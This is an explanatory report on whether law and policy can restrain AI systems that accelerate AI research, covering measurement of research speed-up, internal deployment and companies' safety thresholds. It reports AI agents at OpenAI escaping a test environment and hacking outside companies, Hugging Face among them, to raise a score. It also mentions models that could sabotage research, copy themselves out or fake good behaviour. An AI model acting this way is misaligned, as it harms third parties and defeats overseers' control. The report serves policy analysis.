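# Can regulation restrain the deployment of AI systems that accelerate AI research?

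## What is being restrained, and why

AI research, the work of making AI systems more capable, consists of running experiments, training models and writing the code for both. Leading AI companies now use their existing models for much of this work, which helps them develop the next models sooner. The question for law and policy is whether anyone can restrain such systems, either by keeping them off the market or by limiting how the companies use them internally.

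AI research covers many kinds of work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, counts data collection, new training methods, better chips and new tools for models as AI research. It divides the core work roughly between research scientists, who form hypotheses and design experiments, and research engineers, who write the code, monitor the runs and fix what breaks. AI models were adopted first for the engineering work.

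How much the models help depends on what one measures. A task speed-up is how many times faster a person finishes one kind of task with AI help. The research speed-up, which is usually smaller, is how many times faster AI capabilities advance than they would without AI help. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company believes this overstates the real gain. Anthropic also tests each Claude release on speeding up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude made the code about three times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. Neither figure measures the research speed-up. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's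 benchmark scores had lately improved about twice as fast as in earlier years.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence. Laws often classify models by the amount of computation used in training instead of by capability, because a company can count that computation before anyone has tested the model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶.

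### The feedback loop

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* quotes that proviso, but many later quotations omit it. Good thought human survival depended on building the machine early, and he did not advocate restraint.

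The current version of the argument requires only that AI speed up AI research, not that it beat people at everything. A company trains a model, and its researchers use it to write code and run experiments, so the same staff finish the next model sooner. That model is better at research and takes over more of the work, so the one after it comes sooner still. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, though people disagree about when it begins. In June 2026, Anthropic reserved the term for an AI system that designs and develops its successor with no human help, and wrote that it had not yet reached that point. Three months later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, applied the term to the loop already running across the industry.

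Whether the loop runs away depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder. Suppose one generation of models takes twelve months of unaided research, and each generation multiplies the speed of research by 1.5. If every generation needs the same amount of research, the next ones take 8 months, then 5.3, then 3.6, and in theory infinitely many generations would fit into the two years after the first. But the easy improvements tend to be made first. If every generation needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the two effects cancel and a new model arrives every twelve months. If research gets harder faster than that, progress slows down even as AI does more of the work.

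The tasks AI cannot do also limit how much it can speed up research. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the slow parts of a process limit the whole. If AI does 90% of the work ten times faster and leaves the remaining 10% untouched, the whole goes about 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did that 90% instantly, the whole would go only ten times faster. Anthropic has already met a mild case of this. Once Claude wrote most of the code, the people who review code became the bottleneck.

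The participants in CSET's workshop, a closed-door meeting in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society, could not agree on which of these pictures is right. Toner and colleagues describe four:

- In the "explosion" model, AI does a growing share of the research and the boost goes from perhaps 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond.
- In the "fizzle" model, AI also takes over more and more, but the returns are too small to sustain the acceleration and capabilities level off.
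- In the Amdahl's law model, some activities resist automation and hold everything else to a manageable pace.
- In the "expanding pie" model, progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

They also found that new data may not settle the matter in advance, which is more awkward for a regulator. Someone who expects fast progress can put any weakness in current models down to tooling problems that will soon vanish, while someone who expects slow progress can put any success down to the task being unusually easy to specify and grade. The disagreement can therefore last a long time. Still, the participants broadly agreed that an explosion is possible and warrants preparation now.

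Evidence since then has narrowed the dispute to research judgement, meaning the choice of what to try next and when to give up. Salvaggio, a sceptic, cites a study from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents tackled the research questions of unpublished papers and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. Anthropic's own data suggest that AI judgement is improving. The company took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and had a Claude model compare the human's next step with an AI's proposal. The Claude model preferred the proposals of the best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases, and those of the best model of April 2026 in 64%. But where the human's choice had been strong to begin with, it preferred the AI's only about 20% of the time. Judgement therefore seems to be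 a real bottleneck as of mid-2026, though a smaller one than before.

### Why speed is a danger, and what restraint costs

A large speed-up in AI research worries people even when they have no complaint about any particular model. One reason, according to Toner and colleagues, is that people understand less of the research as AI does more of it, because the process leaves fewer results that a human can read and less time to read them. The other is that everyone outside the process, from executives to legislators, has less time to notice a new capability and respond. A three-month safety test fits easily into an eight-month gap between models, but it takes up nearly all of a 3.6-month gap, and competition makes it tempting to cut the test.

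A company's lead also compounds, because having the best internal model helps it get the next one sooner. If the company keeps its best models to itself, outsiders no longer know what exists. Toner and colleagues warn of "major strategic surprise", in which progress accelerates enormously inside a company but has little visible effect until the resulting systems start to act in the world. Faults could compound in the same way. In the scenario Anthropic is least comfortable with, models build their successors, and today's rare cases of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developers intended) become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation.

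Restraining these systems would also hold back the good they could do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down, but he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. On that view, each month of delay would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Safety researchers would also lose a tool. In an Anthropic experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

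Financial stakes and competition with China also complicate restraint. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to AI, and that American companies and officials feared that slowing down alone would give Chinese developers the lead. Anthropic makes a related safety argument that a slowdown could leave everyone worse off if it only lets the least cautious developers catch up.

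### Release and internal use

"Deployment" has two meanings in this debate, and much policy depends on the difference. External deployment makes a model available to customers or the public. Internal deployment, as Apollo Research (2025) define it, makes a model available only to the organisation that developed it. Internal deployment is enough to speed up AI research, because that requires only the model and the developer's own staff and computers.

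Frontier companies also use their newest models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic began using a version of its Claude Mythos model internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. Four months after internal use began, it had still not released the model to the public. A law that forbade the sale of Mythos until it passed some test would not have stopped Anthropic from using it for research during those four months. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues more generally that tests before release do nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use, when it might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's control.

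*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay on the AI Futures Notes blog, goes further and argues that delaying release alone may do harm. On its account, the model that automates research inside a company shapes the goals of the models that come after it. If that model is misaligned, checking a far more capable successor at release comes too late, because the successor may be able to fake good behaviour, or its owners may find it too useful to withhold. The essay also argues that the delay keeps the public ignorant of what AI can do and concentrates the best systems in a few hands. It therefore advises against delaying release unless development and internal use slow down as well.

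The essay acknowledges that releasing a model has drawbacks. Release gives criminals access to the model. It also lets rival companies use the model for their own AI research or train on its outputs, which the essay calls plausibly the biggest drawback. A release ban therefore restrains the spread of the research speed-up to other companies, but not the loop of AI speeding up AI research inside the company that built the model.

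In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, AI agents at OpenAI escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of at least two outside companies to get a better score on the test. One of the companies was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR's investigation found about 700 agents took part in the attack over six days and some 1,200 traded messages on an unauthorised board. The model mainly responsible was for internal use only and OpenAI had no plan to release it, so a rule about releases would not have applied to it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concluded that the guardrails on the company's public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. The incident was a failure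 of containment during a test, though, and provides little evidence about how fast AI research was going.

### Pacing, pausing and banning

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack forced the company to pause its own model training. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it had 1,224 signatures the next day and that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The signatories wrote that capabilities might soon advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that no company or country could risk slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

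The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the wording far too soft. Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was deliberate and sensible, because it let people sign even if they disagreed about the size of the danger. But it also means the signatures show support for being able to slow down, and much less about when to do so. The signatories also do not speak for the whole workforce. By one count against LinkedIn figures, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff.

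In his September essay, Amodei went further and called for a slower pace now. He argued that AI's growing role in building AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and that a more capable swarm with the same faults as OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within six to twelve months. He proposes first embedding outside evaluators in each company, then setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. He saw little sense in slowing down in 2023, when the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He now argues that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

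Pacing in this sense means slowing the rate at which capabilities advance while development continues. A pause stops some activity for a time. In March 2023, for instance, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. A ban has no end date, though it may include conditions for lifting it. In October 2025, a group of experts and public figures called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. These categories overlap in practice. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a given capability level come into being, and the first of its four options is a temporary pause.

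Some critics think pacing AI development is not enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had read Amodei's essay as an offer to slow to 50, but he thinks the only safe course is to stop. After Anthropic announced in November that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, he revised his estimate of the new speed from 50 to 85. The two men disagree mostly about the value of extra time. Amodei believes work on today's models makes later ones safer, in which case slowing down lowers the risk. But slowing down would only delay a disaster if nobody can identify the danger before reaching it.

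## How research speed-up is measured

A law that applies once AI has sped up research by a set factor needs a way to measure the speed-up. Nobody can observe it directly, because that would require a second copy of the company doing the same research without AI. Researchers estimate it in two ways. Some measure how much AI helps with individual tasks and use the results to estimate its effect on research as a whole. Others track how fast a company's models improve and then estimate how much of any change AI caused.

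### From faster tasks to faster research

Working upwards from tasks uses the arithmetic of Amdahl's law. Let p be the share of the work that AI helps with, and s the task speed-up on that share. Work that used to take one unit of time now takes 1 − p for the part without AI help and p/s for the rest, which gives

overall speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes tasks that take up half of a research project's time ten times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so it goes about 1.8 times faster. AI can't double the project's speed unless it speeds up tasks that take up more than half of the original time, however fast it makes them.

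The value of p is easy to get wrong because it refers to the share of time the work took before AI. In the example, the half of the work that AI helps with now takes 0.05 of 0.55 units, or 9% of the working day. Someone who asked staff how they spend their time today and put 9% into the formula would get a speed-up of 1.09. The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of tasks, but in practice they do more of the tasks that AI has made faster.

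Even with the right p and s, the result is only a speed-up of labour. The research speed-up is smaller, because research also needs computing power for experiments, and faster staff do not get more of it. Anthropic reported a figure of four for its staff when they used the Mythos model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be just as well off without its AI if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. It calls so large an effect very unlikely.

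Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the gain in researchers' output from the eightfold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, and applied several standard economic models. Under every model, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree with the assumptions, and the one about the code is doubtful, since Anthropic itself warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality.

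### Timing people and asking them

The cleanest way to measure a task speed-up is a randomised trial. In early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list the tasks they planned to do, randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one, and compared the times. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR also found that developers' own estimates of their speed can be quite unreliable.

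Those tools are long out of date, and a second trial, which METR started in August 2025, is more informative about measurement. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Tasks took those ten 18% less time with AI and took the newcomers 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR (2026) believes the true gain was probably larger, because the developers and tasks with the most to gain were often missing from the trial. More developers now refused to do half their work without AI. Of those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to report how long any single task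 took.

The method therefore becomes unreliable as AI makes a larger difference. METR has suggested running shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving all participants the same fixed tasks.

Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people knowing how fast they would have been without AI. In a METR survey from May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times faster with AI but producing work worth only 1.4 to 2 times as much. METR (2026) had expected such a gap. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown among open-source developers. Anthropic has used staff surveys as evidence about its own models, but METR (2026) found that one of these surveys provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse.

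Anthropic's published figures also mostly describe individual tasks. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude succeeded 76% of the time on Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This success rate doesn't measure speed, and even a large speed-up on one task can have little effect on the overall speed of research. For example, Claude sped up training code 52-fold, which is a value of s for one narrow job. If that job had taken up 5% of research time, the formula would give an overall gain of about 5%.

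*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by late September 2026 Anthropic had estimated its overall research speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more. The estimate appeared in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model. Anthropic also has data on how much of its research AI has taken over. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from these data that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. But these data are closer to p than to a measure of speed, and the extrapolation assumes that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones.

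### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR measured the pace of progress itself in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not try those models or ask to.

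The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the company would make roughly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa points out that it covers only the error in each model's score, and leaves out the choice of models and the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. The difficulty assumption matters because an index of this kind has no natural unit. Ten points near the top of the scale could represent more or less progress than ten points lower down, depending on how much harder one assumes the harder tasks are. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across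 different analysis choices, and most of the alternative difficulty assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR considered the benchmarks together with evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

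METR was less sure how much of the acceleration AI had caused. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation. It thought factors other than AI had probably contributed substantially to the acceleration in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

These numbers imply a research speed-up somewhat below two. Suppose the pace went from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase. Without AI the pace would have been 1.2, and 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7. The speed-up is a little higher than that because AI also contributed to the earlier pace. A law with a trigger at two would have to specify whether it compares today's pace with the past pace or with what today's pace would be without AI, because the same company could reach the trigger on one comparison but not the other.

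### The redactions and a rival explanation

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where a redaction mattered. However, it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

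The redactions weaken some findings more than others. Outsiders can see the AECI scores behind the 1.9 figure and fit their own trends to them. They cannot check the 80% figure in the same way because, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is what keeps the pace high. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.) A regulator relying on the public report to defend a decision could therefore show that progress had sped up, but would struggle to show why. Publishing the redacted evidence would not settle the question either since, according to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations.

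Outsiders have already tried other ways to fit the data. Mowshowitz thinks one could argue from the public models alone that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then continued at the old pace. That is hard to argue once the unreleased models are included, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with different subsets of models. A jump at Mythos also fitted well there, but only if the pace afterwards rose to 1.63 times the earlier rate.

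A more serious challenge is that coding agents may not have caused the speed-up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist responded to METR's report by comparing Anthropic with OpenAI. The pace of progress in OpenAI's models roughly doubled in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace of progress also roughly doubled. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were poor. Anthropic's doubling may be the result of the same training method taking effect a year later.

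Industry data give this explanation some support. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as fast as other models'. The explanation also overlaps with that of METR, which attributes much of the change in late 2025 to factors other than AI. The two explanations differ on why Anthropic was still improving so quickly a year later, and the evidence that might show which is right is largely redacted.

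### Benchmarks that wear out

Capability benchmarks could give a regulator earlier warning, because they test whether a model can do research work before that work has produced a better model. But models become too capable for the benchmarks to measure well. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes about half the time. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

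The interval was so wide because the benchmark was nearly saturated, meaning that the best models passed almost every task. Evaluators can locate a model's limit only if it fails a fair number of tasks, and METR had few tasks long enough to cause those failures. For many of the long tasks, it had also guessed how long humans would take instead of measuring it. Anthropic had a similar problem with saturation. In August 2026 it still thought its research was going less than twice as fast as it would without AI, but Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident because its most concrete task tests were saturating.

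METR responded with harder tests. The update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, was published on 20 November. Its full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks as much longer and more open-ended. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse where the work called for judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

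These results show a trade-off for anyone who wants to write a benchmark into a rule. A computer can grade coding and mathematics, which makes them easy to test and to train on, so models improve at them fastest. Open-ended tasks are closer to what research needs, but a person has to grade them, and a company could dispute a grade it disliked.

Benchmarks may also exaggerate what models do in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside each company. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If Naam is right, a law that set its threshold in time horizons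 would take effect well before models could do research tasks of that length.

### Testing research judgement

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tries to measure one part of research judgement separately from coding. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results but doesn't write the code. A second AI agent, the same one in every run, carries out each experiment on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI, and reports back. The eight tasks include choosing training data and fine-tuning a model, and each attempt gets 40 hours of chip time.

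Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline. The main score is the expert's computing time divided by the model's computing time to reach the same result, so a model that needs 20 hours where the expert needs 40 scores 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a score of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The leading models' scores had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. But when Jaffe and Sherburn measured only the quality of the final result, ignoring chip time, they found no acceleration. That measure had doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. Whether the same runs suggest explosive or steady progress therefore depends on whether one cares more about reaching a good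 result quickly or about reaching a better one.

The tasks are also tidier than real research, because each gives the model a quick and reliable score to improve. Jaffe and Sherburn removed that score from four tasks, and Opus 5.0's result on them fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, so it was more likely than the strongest experts to mistake random variation for an improvement. Those experts first checked how much results varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that.

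Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined known methods, and the rest tuned or modified existing ones. The tasks may not reward invention, so the result is not clear evidence of a limit on AI. The problems are also chosen in advance, so the test does not measure the ability to decide what is worth working on.

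### Forecasts and the limits of computing power

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes forecasts of research automation. One milestone in these forecasts is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

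The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after METR's assessment, went much further. All its authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research, so doubts about such estimates also apply to the forecast. If AI were speeding up research by a factor of only 1.1, there would be little speed-up to compound.

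The usual objection is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and AI assistance does not create more chips. Cotra uses a simple model to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be if overall progress has doubled. Capabilities improve through better algorithms and more training computation. If each supplied half the earlier growth and computation kept growing at the old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the researchers' speed-up.

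Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of their product. For discovery to go two to three times faster with computing power on its old path, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Discoveries also get harder as people use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that labour must speed up about ten times. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but they show how labour can speed up more than tenfold while overall progress is only twice as fast.

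In the same model, larger gains are hard to get. Without extra computing power, researchers who work 10 times faster make discoveries only about 3.2 times faster, and those who work 100 times faster make them 10 times faster. Even these figures may be optimistic, because the model assumes extra labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If some large experiments are unavoidable, faster researchers will have to wait for them, which will limit the overall speed-up, as in Amdahl's law.

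Better research judgement could loosen this limit by getting more out of each experiment. In TasteVal, a score of 2 means reaching the expert's result in half the time on the same chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the estimated chance that improving judgement alone would lead to runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, since their tasks used one chip and one experiment at a time, while frontier companies run many large experiments in parallel.

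*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further over the next year. This is the most direct evidence that anyone with access to a frontier company's internal data has offered against the objection that bottlenecks will prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, so outsiders cannot tell how well METR tested for a shortage of computing power.

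## How evaluation results feed into decisions to release or use a model

A measured speed-up in AI research restrains a company only if a rule sets consequences for it. At the frontier companies, that rule is mostly the company's own safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

### From test to decision

Before deploying Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR access to the model for ten business days. METR (2026) ran a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research assignment and a contest in training a small language model quickly, but most of its evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit, and approved the final text for the model's system card.

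Anthropic decides whether to develop or deploy its models, and METR has no vote. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves these decisions. Brinsa identifies the officer as Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who defended the redactions in METR's assessment. The officer and the chief executive together make the final judgement on the company's risk assessments, and must tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, what they decided. They need those bodies' approval only if their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would pose much of the risk anyway.

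Anthropic publishes its main risk assessments, called Risk Reports, every three to six months rather than with each model release. Each report covers all public models, plus any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. That includes, at a minimum, any internal model the company is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that the risk is greater. The policy does not require it to stop using the model in the meantime. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before internal deployment, so the company does check first, but it may not publish its analysis until well after it has started using the model.

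### Thresholds for AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research can be crossed in two ways. One is for its models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at "double the rate of progress" it would otherwise expect.
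- That pace is also double the fastest it has seen, over at least three model generations, without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that the automation of research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

A company whose researchers had become twice as productive would still be well short of the policy's threshold, which is a doubling of the rate of progress. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of algorithmic progress in a single year.

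Anthropic has clarified this definition twice since it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The February text referred to compressing two years of progress from the period 2018–2024 into one. In April, Anthropic (2026) explained that readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which it had not intended. In July, Anthropic addressed a case in which research has become so difficult that it would run at half its old pace without AI, and AI restores the old pace. AI then doubles the speed of research, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because steady progress gives little reason to expect a runaway loop. This fits the threshold's purpose of catching the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, but it also means that a company could come to depend on AI for half its progress without crossing the threshold.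 Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 each have two levels for AI research.

| Framework | Threshold | What crossing it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could replace all research staff, or AI progress doubles because of automation | Safeguards and a public report; a delay only in certain competitive situations |
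| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | The model helps each researcher as much as a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | Fully automated AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
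| Google DeepMind, September 2025, acceleration level | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than it was historically | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, automation level | The model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | The same, with tighter security |

Only OpenAI's "Critical" level calls for a halt, and it is much further away than Anthropic's threshold. It requires a generation of progress in a fifth of the time, which is five times the old pace. A company moving at twice its old pace, which is about what METR found at Anthropic, would be at Anthropic's threshold but less than halfway to OpenAI's. It might also have reached Google DeepMind's first level, depending on what "substantially" means, since the definition gives no number. Google DeepMind's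 framework emphasizes security because the company's 2025 description of the danger was concerned with people misusing such models, leading to the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models". *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) quotes this description.

Anthropic calls for several safeguards when a model crosses the threshold. The company plans ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. It also intends to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees or by the models themselves. Such a model counts as "highly capable", so an outside review is compulsory if the public report leaves out too much for a reader to judge the risk.

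Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in only two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It then delays as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and its own safeguards are weaker. Companies rarely know this much about each other, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. It remains free to pause in other circumstances and writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so. In the earlier version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, whatever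 competitors did.

### The February and August risk reports

Anthropic's 2026 reports show how a company makes this decision when a model is close to a threshold. In February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the older policy's AI-research threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. In its February Risk Report, it then argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low.

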